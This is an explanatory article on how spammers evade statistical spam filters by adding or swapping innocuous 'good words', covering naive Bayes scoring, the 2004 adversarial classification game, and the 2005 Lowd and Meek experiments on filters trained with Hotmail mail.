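# Test-time attacks on spam filters: changing inessential words so that spam passes as legitimate mail

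## How a spam filter scores words, and how added words change its verdict

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail, usually by giving each message a score and blocking those that score too high. Most filters learn how to score from messages that people have labelled. A test-time attack comes after this learning is finished, and changes a message so that the filter misjudges it. For example, the sender of an advertisement might add a few words that are common in ordinary correspondence, or break up a suspicious word with punctuation, so that the advertisement reaches the inbox. Security researchers also call this evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts 2004 work on spam filters among the earliest known examples.

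*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender intends to deliver to an indiscriminate target despite any measures to prevent it, which makes evasion part of the definition. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, points out that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to thousands of people, an act that a filter reading the text never observes. The filter works because people who send bulk mail tend to write about a narrow range of things in a recognisable style. It therefore uses the words as a proxy for how the message was sent, and a sender can change those words.

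### Learning weights from labelled mail

Early filters used hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules, as he recounts in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). A rule that looked for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. He then switched to counting words in two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of his other mail.

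Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had introduced that approach in 1998 in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. Their program turned each message into a list of features, which are properties that a program can record as values. Most of the features recorded whether a given word appeared in the message. They added about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 properties outside the wording, such as the sender's type of domain. The program learned from 1,538 labelled messages, using the 500 features that were most informative about whether a message was junk. It was then tested on 251 later messages. When it used only words, 97.1% of the messages it blocked were junk. When it used all the features, every message it blocked was junk, and it caught 98.3% of the junk.

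The learning method was naive Bayes, and it amounts to little more than counting. Suppose that "mortgage" appears in 45 of every 1,000 spam messages and in 10 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. Seeing the word makes spam 4.5 times as likely, relative to legitimate mail, as it was before. Each further word multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. They don't ("mortgage" and "refinance" travel together), hence "naive", but the method sorts mail well anyway. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

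score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + the sum, over the message's features, of log [ P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate) ]

The first term is a constant that reflects how much of all mail is spam. Every other term is a fixed weight for one feature, and for "mortgage" the weight is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or about 1.5. The constant and the weights also account for the evidence from absent words. The filter calls the message spam if the score exceeds a threshold. A word has a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. The attack literature calls words with negative weights "good words".

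Logistic regression, which this literature often calls "maximum entropy", gives a filter of the same form, a list of weights and a threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, explain that the two differ in how they are trained. Naive Bayes models how each kind of mail produces its words and calculates the weights from word counts, while logistic regression searches directly for the weights that make the correct labels most probable given the words. If two words nearly always appear together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, but logistic regression can split one weight between them. Logistic regression also has an explicit training objective, which a defender can rewrite to allow for the worst edit an attacker could make.

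### The "cheap mortgage" example

*AML in Cybersecurity* (Vakanski, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a small example by Daniel Lowd. A filter scores the message "Cheap mortgage now!!!" by adding a weight of 1.0 for "cheap" and 1.5 for "mortgage"; nothing else in the message counts. The total of 2.5 is above the filter's threshold of 1.0, so the filter blocks the message.

The spammer has to lower the score by more than 1.5 to get the message past the filter. The filter gives "Eugene" and "Oregon" weights of -1.0 each, as it might if many of its users lived in that city and wrote about it. Adding one word lowers the score to 1.5, which is still too high, but adding both lowers it to 0.5, and the message passes with its offer unchanged.

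The filter's owner can respond by retraining on mail that includes the new trick:

| | Original weights | Weights after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| mortgage | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Eugene | -1.0 | -0.5 |
| Oregon | -1.0 | -0.5 |
| "Cheap mortgage now!!!" | 2.5 (spam) | 3.5 (spam) |
| The same with "Eugene Oregon" added | 0.5 (passes) | 2.5 (spam) |

The attack works because the score is the sum of the words' weights, and no weight depends on the rest of the message. "Eugene" shifts the score toward legitimate by the same amount at the end of a mortgage advertisement as in a letter from a neighbour. A spammer who has found a good word can therefore add it to any advertisement.

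Retraining corrects the verdict on this message, but it can also push legitimate mail closer to being blocked, which the slides don't mention. For example, if the only weighted words in a genuine letter from a bank in Eugene are "mortgage", "Eugene" and "Oregon", retraining raises its score from -0.5, which is comfortably legitimate, to 1.0, which is exactly at the threshold. One more mildly suspicious word would then block it.

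### In what sense the added words are irrelevant

"Eugene" and "Oregon" are irrelevant to the recipient because they don't change what the message sells or asks the reader to do. Spam needs what Cormack calls a payload, such as an advertisement, the bait for a fraud or a piece of malware, and it fails if the payload doesn't arrive or nobody acts on it. A word is irrelevant if the sender can add, remove or replace it without damaging the payload.

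The same words are good evidence for classifying ordinary mail. In the filter's training mail, messages that mentioned Eugene were more often legitimate, and a filter that ignored this would make more mistakes on ordinary mail. Graham considered this a great strength of the statistical approach. Words like "though", "tonight" and "apparently" were rare in his spam and lowered a message's score as strongly as "unsubscribe" raised it, so an innocent email that happened to contain the word "sex" would still get through. He called the name of the programming language Lisp "a kind of password" because it appeared in much of his legitimate mail and none of his spam.

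Graham's essay also includes a spam message that got past his filter. It happened to contain "perl", "python", "scripting" and the name of a friend of his. The filter judged each message by the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail, and in this message twelve of them indicated legitimate mail. Graham rightly treated this as a rare accident. But anyone who can find out or guess which words the filter associates with legitimate mail can deliberately add them to spam to get it through.

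Words are therefore reliable evidence only while nobody chooses them with the filter in mind. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) traces the problem to an assumption behind essentially all learning from data: that the process producing the data does not change in response to the learner, which is false when spammers adapt to the filter.

Mail also changes when nobody is attacking the filter. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes a flood of spam in April 2003 for playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The flood soon subsided, and most of the terms peculiar to it stopped being useful for prediction. A filter can follow such shifts by relearning as it goes. Dalvi and colleagues objected that methods for tracking drift let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier, as happens in an attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues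 (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, saw such attacks as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises against it.

A spammer can leave every incriminating word in a message and add enough good words to outweigh them in the sum. This suggests Graham was too hopeful when he argued that spammers who knew exactly how his filter worked would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, reducing the sales pitch to something like "Thought you should check out the following" and a link. The added words don't have to spoil the pitch, since Fawcett reports that spammers were already adding common words in ways that kept them hidden or unobtrusive on the reader's screen. Graham's better argument was that each user should have a filter trained on their own mail, because a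 spammer can't easily learn which words a stranger's filter counts as good. However, those words are just as effective once a spammer finds them.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The claim that a filter resists attack is meaningless without a description of the attack. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system, and capability, which includes the changes the attacker can make to the data.

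The spammer wants the filter to classify spam as legitimate while otherwise running as normal. Some spammers need one particular message to get through, and others have the much easier task of getting any version of the advertisement through.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the filter. An attacker with full knowledge (the "white-box" case) can read the filter's weights and pick the words with the most negative ones. An attacker who can only query the filter can send test messages, perhaps to their own account with the same mail provider, and see which ones arrive. An attacker with no access has to guess which words are common in legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli caution that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows the target is a spam filter, and so has a fair idea of what kind of data it learned from and which kinds of edits might change its score. Full knowledge is rare in practice,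 but analysts study it because it gives the worst case.

Permitted changes are the edits that an analysis allows, such as "add at most 20 words" or "replace words with synonyms". The limits assumed in much of the later research on attacks fit spam badly. Work on image classifiers has mostly assumed that the attacker receives a picture and may alter it only very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would be bound by such a rule and found no compelling example. They class spam as a "content-constrained" attack, in which the sender may write any message from scratch as long as it still delivers the advertisement.

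Analysts adopt a cap of 20 words as a simplification to make the problem tractable. The real limit is economic. As Dalvi and colleagues note, a spammer won't keep editing past the point where the email no longer helps to sell the product. A proof that a filter is safe against 20 added words therefore doesn't show that it is safe against 21.

These attacks target a filter that has already learned its weights. A training-time attack, or poisoning, instead adds or changes training examples so that the filter learns the wrong rule.

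### Why blocking legitimate mail costs more

A false negative is spam that a filter lets through, and a false positive is legitimate mail that it blocks. Test-time attacks aim to cause false negatives. A stricter filter would let less spam through, but it would also block more legitimate mail, so the harm from false positives limits how strict a filter can be.

Sahami and colleagues had their filter block a message only if its estimated probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%. Androutsopoulos and colleagues explained that if blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as admitting a spam message, the filter should block only when the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A cutoff of 99.9% corresponds to λ = 999, which treats blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as admitting 999 spam messages.

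They then tested naive Bayes on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In one configuration the filter caught about 74% of the spam, and 99.43% of what it blocked was spam, which works out to two legitimate messages blocked. With λ at 999, each of those two counted as much as 999 missed spams, and the filter scored about four times worse than no filter. Blocking even one would have made it worse than no filter, because the whole collection held only 481 spams. They concluded that the filter wasn't safe to use if it deleted what it blocked. They thought a λ of 9 or 1 was reasonable if blocked mail went back to its sender with a request to try another address, and at those values the filter was clearly worth using.

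A ratio of 999 is an assumption about users, and other estimates are much lower. Graham put missing a legitimate email at "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, for most people. He also noticed that the danger grows as filters improve, because people stop checking what a good filter has caught. Fawcett reports the argument of a mail-filtering company's technology chief that even a few false positives defeat the purpose of filtering, since users then have to go through the spam folder by hand. Cormack allows that the usual ranking of the two errors may not hold for phishing messages and viruses, which can do serious harm if they get through.

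In the mortgage example, the owner of the original filter could have caught the doctored message without retraining, by lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.4. That would also have blocked every legitimate message that scored between 0.4 and 1.0.

Raising the threshold to avoid false positives helps the attacker. On the log-odds scale, a cutoff of 99.9% is about 6.9, while an even-odds cutoff is 0. A spam that scores 10 then has to lose only a little over 3 points to pass, instead of 10. Lowd and Meek ran their main tests on filters that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, and when they briefly tried a stricter limit of 5%, the filters were indeed more vulnerable to good words.

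## An attacker who knows the filter: the 2004 game between spammer and classifier

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal analysis of how a spammer should edit messages to evade a filter, and of how the filter should change in response. They described the problem as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer can read every weight in the filter, and the owner knows what the spammer stands to gain and how much each edit reduces that gain.

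### What each player gains and pays

The owner receives a payoff for each verdict. In the experiments, a correct verdict scored 1, letting a spam message through scored −1, and blocking a legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000, depending on the run. As in the tests by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, the relative penalties for the two errors set the filter's threshold. With a penalty of 10, a wrong verdict scores 11 points less than a right one on a legitimate message and 2 points less on spam. Blocking therefore gives the higher expected payoff only when the odds of spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5, a threshold of about 1.7 on the log-odds scale. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the threshold to about 3.9 and 6.2.

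The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, gains nothing for a blocked one, and loses some amount for every change to a message. If each added word loses the spammer 1, the spammer can add up to 20 words to get a message through without a net loss. The spammer can't alter anyone else's legitimate mail.

Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every edit either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and they expected the calculation to be intractable for more general penalties. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 messages, which can be divided into spam and legitimate mail in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways.

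The players therefore move in turn. The owner first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, assuming nobody will attack it. The spammer then finds the best edits against that filter, and the owner finds the best filter against those edits.

### The cheapest disguise

Call the amount by which a spam message's score exceeds the threshold its gap. The spammer has to make changes that together lower the score by at least the gap, and wants to pay as little as possible for them. For each change i that the spammer could make, let cᵢ be its cost and rᵢ the amount by which it lowers the score, and let dᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The problem is then to

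minimise Σ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢdᵢ ≥ gap

with at most one change to any one feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the edited message that solves this the "minimum cost camouflage" of the original. If it costs less than the 20 that the spammer would earn, the spammer sends it. Otherwise the original goes out unaltered and the filter blocks it.

In the mortgage example the gap is 1.5. If each changed word counts as one unit, the smallest disguise that closes the gap adds both "Eugene" and "Oregon", whose weights are -1.0 each, for a total of 2 units.

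This is a version of the knapsack problem. In its usual form, someone packing a bag of limited capacity chooses among items of different sizes and values to carry the most value. The spammer instead looks for the set of changes that reaches a required total while altering the message as little as possible. Each change is all or nothing, so choosing the most efficient changes first can alter the message more than necessary. Suppose that the spammer wants to add as few characters as possible, and that the filter also gives the ten-letter word "apparently" a weight of -1.6. "Eugene" and "Oregon" each lower the score more per character, but the spammer would need both, which adds 12 characters. "Apparently" covers the gap alone with 10.

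The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding all the scores to whole units. Their program goes through the features one at a time and records the lowest-cost way to achieve each possible reduction with the features covered so far. Each new entry depends only on earlier ones, so the work grows with the size of the gap multiplied by the number of possible changes. Finer rounding brings the answer as close to exact as desired. The program can also skip messages that the spammer can't disguise within the cost limit. For example, if no change lowers the score by more than half a point per unit of cost, a spammer limited to 20 units can lower it by at most 10 points, which is too little for a message with a gap of 11.

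When every added word has the same cost, the spammer can skip all of this and use a greedy search, adding good words in order from the one that lowers the score most and stopping as soon as the message passes. Here the search always finds the lowest-cost disguise, because the five best good words lower the score at least as much as any other five, and the same holds for any other number.

### How the filter changes in response

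The spammer's edits change how probable a given message is among spam, but not how probable it is among legitimate mail. The owner can recalculate the probability among spam, because the owner knows how the spammer chooses edits. The resulting adversary-aware filter handles each incoming message in four steps:

1. It calculates the probability of the message among legitimate mail, exactly as before.
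2. It checks whether a spammer would have sent the message in this form without editing it. That is so if the old filter would have passed it anyway, or if every disguise would have cost too much. If so, the message's original probability among spam counts. If not, that probability drops to zero.
3. It finds every other spam message whose cheapest disguise is exactly the message received, and adds up the probabilities of those originals among spam.
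4. It adds the results of steps 2 and 3, and uses the total in place of the old probability among spam when it weighs the expected payoffs of the two verdicts.

Suppose that "Eugene" and "Oregon" are the only good words, and that the filter receives the mortgage advertisement with both added. Removing "Eugene" raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5. The old filter would have blocked that version, and adding "Eugene" is the smallest change that would disguise it, so its probability goes into the sum. The same is true of the versions without "Oregon" and without either word. These originals are far more common among spam than the received message is. If one spam message in 1,000 mentions Eugene, removing the word makes the message 999 times as probable among spam.

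The genuine letter from a bank in Eugene, whose weighted words are "mortgage", "Eugene" and "Oregon", fares better than it did under simple retraining. Its score under the old weights is -0.5. Without "Eugene" it would score 0.5 and still pass, so a spammer wouldn't have needed to add that word. The same is true of "Oregon". A message with only "mortgage" would need a disguise, but one added word would be enough. The letter is therefore not the minimal disguise of any message, so step 3 adds nothing and the letter still passes.

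Step 3 could involve an enormous number of originals, since a spammer might have added any combination of the words in a message. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a message is the easiest disguise of some original, it is also the easiest disguise of every intermediate version that contains only some of the edits. The filter can therefore shorten the search by undoing one change at a time to find every suspicious word. Adding up only these single-change versions underestimates the full sum, but Dalvi and colleagues found that it worked well in practice.

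### Results on Ling-Spam

They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, the mailing-list collection with 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. In the first of three scenarios, the spammer added words, and each word counted as one unit. In the second, each added character counted as a tenth of a unit, which allowed 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and each swap counted as one unit.

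The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed, with the number of legitimate messages it blocked in parentheses.

| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 (2) | 124 (1) | 165 (1) |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 (2) | 481 (1) | 481 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 (0) | 123 (0) | 164 (0) |
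| Naive Bayes, added characters | 477 (2) | 477 (1) | 477 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, added characters | 94 (0) | 124 (0) | 165 (0) |
| Naive Bayes, synonym swaps | 408 (2) | 413 (1) | 414 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, synonym swaps | 164 (1) | 196 (0) | 229 (0) |

At the lowest penalty, naive Bayes caught about four fifths of the spam when nobody attacked it, and none once the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adversary-aware filter restored almost all of the lost detection. The 93 messages it still missed are probably spam that the original filter would have passed without any edits, so the spammer had no reason to change them.

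It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes did with no attack under way. This is because of step 2. If a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the fact that it isn't disguised is evidence that no spammer sent it.

Computing the attack took under 5 milliseconds per message when the spammer added words or substituted synonyms, and about half a second when the penalty for changes depended on the number of characters.

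### Why synonym swaps are harder to undo

Synonym swaps fooled naive Bayes less often than added words did, because most words have few synonyms and some spam could not be disguised this way. But the adversary-aware filter recovered less well from synonym swaps than from added words. At the lowest penalty, it missed 164 spam messages, about a third of the spam. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason follows from their formula.

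Suppose a spammer adds "Eugene" to an advertisement that the old filter would have blocked. The new filter compares the probability of the original advertisement among spam with the probability of the received message, including "Eugene", among legitimate mail. Most legitimate messages don't mention Eugene, so adding the word makes the message less probable among legitimate mail. The new filter therefore scores the disguised message as more strongly spam than the old filter would have scored the original. The same holds for any good word that appears in fewer than half of legitimate messages.

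Now suppose the spammer replaces "free" with a synonym that is ten times as common in legitimate mail. The message becomes ten times as probable among legitimate mail, and the spammer keeps this advantage even after the filter has allowed for the swap. A factor of ten is worth 2.3 points on the log-odds scale, so if this is the only swap, the filter catches the message only if the version with "free" scored more than 2.3 points above the threshold.

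Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, proposed treating interchangeable words as one feature, so that "money" and "cash" share a weight and swapping them doesn't change the filter's score. This made filters considerably harder to evade in their tests. They also found that the common practice of keeping only the most informative words helps the attacker, who can replace those words with equivalents that the filter ignores.

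### What the players have to know

Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither player would know the other's costs and payoffs exactly, but thought each could make a rough guess. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called the assumption of shared knowledge unrealistic in security, where opponents try to conceal information. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and studied attackers who have to learn about it by sending test messages.

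The owner's knowledge of the spammer matters less than one might expect. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) built a filter that treats the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs as uncertain. It simulates the spammer's decision many times with different values for these, and weights each possible original by how often the simulated spammer turned it into the message received. The 2004 filter instead counts each possible original in full or not at all.

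They tested this filter on Ling-Spam against a spammer who could add at most two words. This was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes, while the new filter missed 5.7%. Both filters blocked about 4% of legitimate mail. On a second collection, Enron-Spam, naive Bayes again missed all the spam and the new filter missed 30.5%. In separate tests with one added word, they varied how likely the spammer thought each message was to be blocked. When this was far from what the filter's owner had assumed, the new filter was more accurate than a version that relied on a single assumed value. The new filter's computing time rises steeply with the number of words the spammer may add.

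The 2004 filter also needs clean training data, because it starts from the probability of each spam message before the spammer disguises it. Spam collected while a filter is already in use is likely to contain good words, which would distort those probabilities. A training-time attack would also distort them.

A more serious weakness is that the adversary-aware filter works only if the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. It detects only the smallest disguise that would have fooled the old filter. Suppose a spammer adds one more good word than the old filter required, so that the mortgage advertisement contains "Eugene", "Oregon" and "tonight", which has a weight of -0.8. The score falls to -0.3. The message would still pass with any one of the three words removed, so none of them looks necessary. The new filter therefore doesn't classify the advertisement as a disguise, and it gets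 through for the same reason as the bank's letter.

A spammer who adds nothing also succeeds. The original "Cheap mortgage now!!!" would have been easy to disguise, so step 2 sets the probability of seeing it among spam to zero, and the filter passes it. The good results on Ling-Spam therefore hold only for a spammer who behaves exactly as the filter's owner predicts.

Real people don't edit spam optimally. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) paid 265 people recruited online to get spam and phishing messages past a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original text. The participants couldn't see the filter's weights, but they learned after each attempt whether the message had passed. The filter blocked 77% of their attempts. Less than 3% of their edits used synonyms, while over 45% changed a word by only a character or two, often to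 misspell it deliberately. A professional spammer would probably do better than these recruits, who had 20 attempts per task. Even so, the 2004 game seems to overstate how well a spammer chooses edits, and its third scenario omits the respelling that participants preferred.

### When both sides keep adapting

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a longer contest on Ling-Spam, in which the spammer added words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's verdicts, then looked for the smallest changes that would disguise spam from the copy. The filter's owner then responded to those disguises as before. The copy performed about as well as the filter it imitated, so the spammer could use it as a realistic stand-in.

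The adversary-aware filter had a higher payoff than plain naive Bayes in every round, with the largest advantage at a penalty of 1,000. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

The cause was a swing in the weights of the good words. Suppose "Eugene" is one of the best good words in the first round. The spammer adds it to a lot of spam, so a model trained on that round's mail no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. In the second round the spammer switches to other words, and "Eugene" disappears from the spam. The next model gives it a strongly negative weight again, and the spammer goes back to it. Each model in the simulation learned only from the latest round. A filter trained on several rounds would presumably swing less, because its training data would still include spam containing "Eugene".

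Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, later studied a related game in which both players move at the same time, and found conditions under which it has exactly one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and each player aims for a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Their conditions require the spammer's options to form a continuous range, whereas a word is either in a message or not.

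Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that each player in the 2004 game adapts only once. They calculated the equilibria of a game in which both adapt fully, and found that the defender has to choose the classification rule partly at random, because an attacker can adapt to a fixed rule, as the shifting word weights illustrate. In their solution, the defender picks a threshold at random from a limited set and blocks anything that would be worth more than that to an attacker.

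Ke and colleagues tried a cruder form of randomness, having the filter reverse 10% of its verdicts. The share of failed attempts rose from 77% to 82%, and participants were still doing worse several attempts after a reversed verdict. But reversing verdicts at that rate would also block about a tenth of all legitimate mail, or roughly 240 messages on Ling-Spam, where plain naive Bayes blocked two. Random thresholds like those Dritsoula and colleagues derived would do less damage, because chance affects only messages that score between the lowest and highest thresholds.

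## An attacker who must guess or probe: the 2005 tests on filters trained with Hotmail mail

The spammer in the 2004 game could read every weight in the filter. Most real spammers have to guess which words make a message look legitimate to a filter, or find out by sending test messages. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, calls guessing a passive attack and testing an active one. He tried both in 2004 on POPFile, a free spam filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. For the active attack, he put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody opens the mail. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through. A user can stop this attack by turning off remote images.

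Spammers could also look up a recipient's vocabulary. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming reported collecting the uncommon words near his address online. About 40% were "pure ham", meaning his filter associated them only with legitimate mail. This worked less well than the 10,000 messages, but it weakens Graham's case for training each filter on its user's own mail.

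In 2004, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* tested two other filters with one short advertisement for a spyware remover. They made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to 984 of the versions with 50 common English words and let none through. With 100 common words, it let 943 through. Random dictionary words were much less effective, and even with 400 of them only 858 versions got through. The other filter, CRM114, blocked every version. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages had very few headers, which most filters rely on heavily.

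### The Hotmail filters

These experiments used one recipient or one advertisement. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, all from before May 2004. The features were the words in the subject and body, plus properties of the headers. Removing features that occurred fewer than ten times left just under 290,000. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

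Each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so all users shared one. A spammer who found a good word could therefore use it against everybody.

Lowd and Meek admitted that blocking 10% of legitimate mail sounds excessive, but attributed some of these errors to users mislabelling messages. At this setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

To compare the two filters' weights, the researchers rescaled them so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding a word with a weight of -0.01 lowers a message's score by 1% of what the median blocked spam needs to pass. Adding words whose weights sum to -1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

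### Guessing without any feedback

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Their average weight was positive in both filters, so 132 of them would raise a message's spam score by 1 under naive Bayes, and 555 would do so under logistic regression. Lowd and Meek gave the same explanation as Graham-Cumming: most email was already spam, and many spammers were padding their messages with random words, so obscure words had become a sign of spam.

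Words that are common in ordinary English did better, but a spammer needed 845 to 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Many of these words are presumably common in spam too, which leaves their weights close to zero.

The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. Spammers can't read other people's legitimate mail, but they can use published English as a substitute, and spam is easy to collect. For each of four samples of English, Lowd and Meek ranked words by how frequent they were in the sample relative to a public archive of spam from April 2004. This amounts to building a rough copy of the naive Bayes filter from public data. The table shows how many top-ranked words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

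| Sample of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions from 1992 | 257 | 149 |

The best sample against one filter was the worst against the other. A spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which sample to use, and so would achieve the lowest figures, 112 and 149, only by luck.

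### Finding good words with test messages

Each test message shows the spammer only whether the filter labels it as spam. One word rarely changes that result when the message is far from the threshold, so most tests of a new word would reveal nothing. The spammer therefore starts by finding a message very close to the threshold.

The filter from the mortgage example has a threshold of 1.0. The spammer doesn't know any of its weights, but has one message that passes, "See you in Oregon tonight", and one that the filter blocks, "Cheap mortgage now". The spammer removes the words of the first message one by one, then adds words from the second, testing every version. With all its original words removed, the message scores 0 and still passes. When the spammer adds "mortgage", the score rises to 1.5 and the filter blocks the message. The last two versions differ by one word and fall on opposite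 sides of the threshold.

The spammer then tries dictionary words one at a time in the version that the filter only just blocked. "Eugene" lowers the message's score to 0.5 and gets it through, so "Eugene" must be a good word. The spammer stops after finding enough good words.

This method can fail if the two versions differ by a word with a very large weight. If the spammer had added "cheap" before "mortgage", the blocked version would have scored 2.5, and "Eugene" alone would not have been enough to get it through. Lowd and Meek found that this was rare in filters with so many features, and the spammer can always start again with a different pair of messages.

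A longer search finds the strongest good words. The spammer also collects bad words, by noting which ones cause the filter to block the version that only just passed, and tests the good words against them. Adding "cheap" to the blocked version raises its score from 1.5 to 2.5. Adding "apparently" as well, which has a weight of -1.6, lowers the score to 0.9, and the message passes. Adding "Eugene" instead lowers it only to 1.5, and the message stays blocked, so "apparently" is the stronger word. The spammer can use each bad word in this way to split the good words into a stronger and a weaker group, and repeats the process to narrow the list.

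Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression (maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the best sample of English | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing for any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
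| Testing for the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The longer search is worthwhile only if the filter protects enough mail. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. The spammer can save time by testing many words in parallel.

Researchers still study this kind of attacker. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests text-message spam filters against a sender who can submit messages and see the verdicts, but knows nothing about how the filters work.

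### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Logistic regression caught more spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it. It also took more words to defeat when the spammer guessed them using the best sample of English. But a spammer who could send test messages needed only about a third as many words to defeat logistic regression as to defeat naive Bayes.

The average good word was about equally strong in both filters, with a weight of -0.024 in naive Bayes and -0.023 in logistic regression. But the strongest good word had a weight of -0.13 in naive Bayes and -0.63 in logistic regression. Getting half of the blocked spam through would take eight words with a weight of -0.13, or two with a weight of -0.63.

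Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so a few very informative words can have a large influence on its decisions. This probably makes it more accurate on ordinary mail, but it also helps a spammer who can search for those words. A spammer who only guesses will find them by luck, if at all.

A filter's owner can reduce the problem by penalising large weights during training. When Lowd and Meek strengthened this penalty, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but logistic regression was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

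### How close a spammer can get to the cheapest disguise

A spammer who works from a list of good words may add more of them than a message needs. In *Adversarial Learning*, also published in 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether a spammer who sees only the filter's verdicts can find a set of changes almost as small as the minimum that Dalvi and colleagues had calculated from the filter's weights.

They proved that the spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice as many changed words as the cheapest one. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description, so it doesn't explode as it would if the spammer had to try every combination of words. The proof requires several conditions:

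- The filter adds up fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold, and it doesn't change during the search.
- The spammer knows which features the filter uses, and can test any combination of them.
- The spammer starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks.
- Every changed word costs the spammer the same.

The method starts from the message that passes the filter and treats it as a heavily altered version of the advertisement. The spammer undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. The search ends when neither step is possible.

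To see why the result is at most twice the minimum, suppose that the search ended with seven changes when three others would have been enough. At least one of those three must close a third or more of the gap between the advertisement's score and the threshold. All seven changes are needed, so any six of them close less than the full gap. If those six are divided into three pairs, at least one pair closes less than a third of the gap. The search could have replaced that pair with the single stronger change, so it would not have ended at seven. The full proof also covers the case where the two sets of changes overlap.

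If features vary continuously, the spammer can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost, even when some changes cost more than others. The spammer needs to change only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost.

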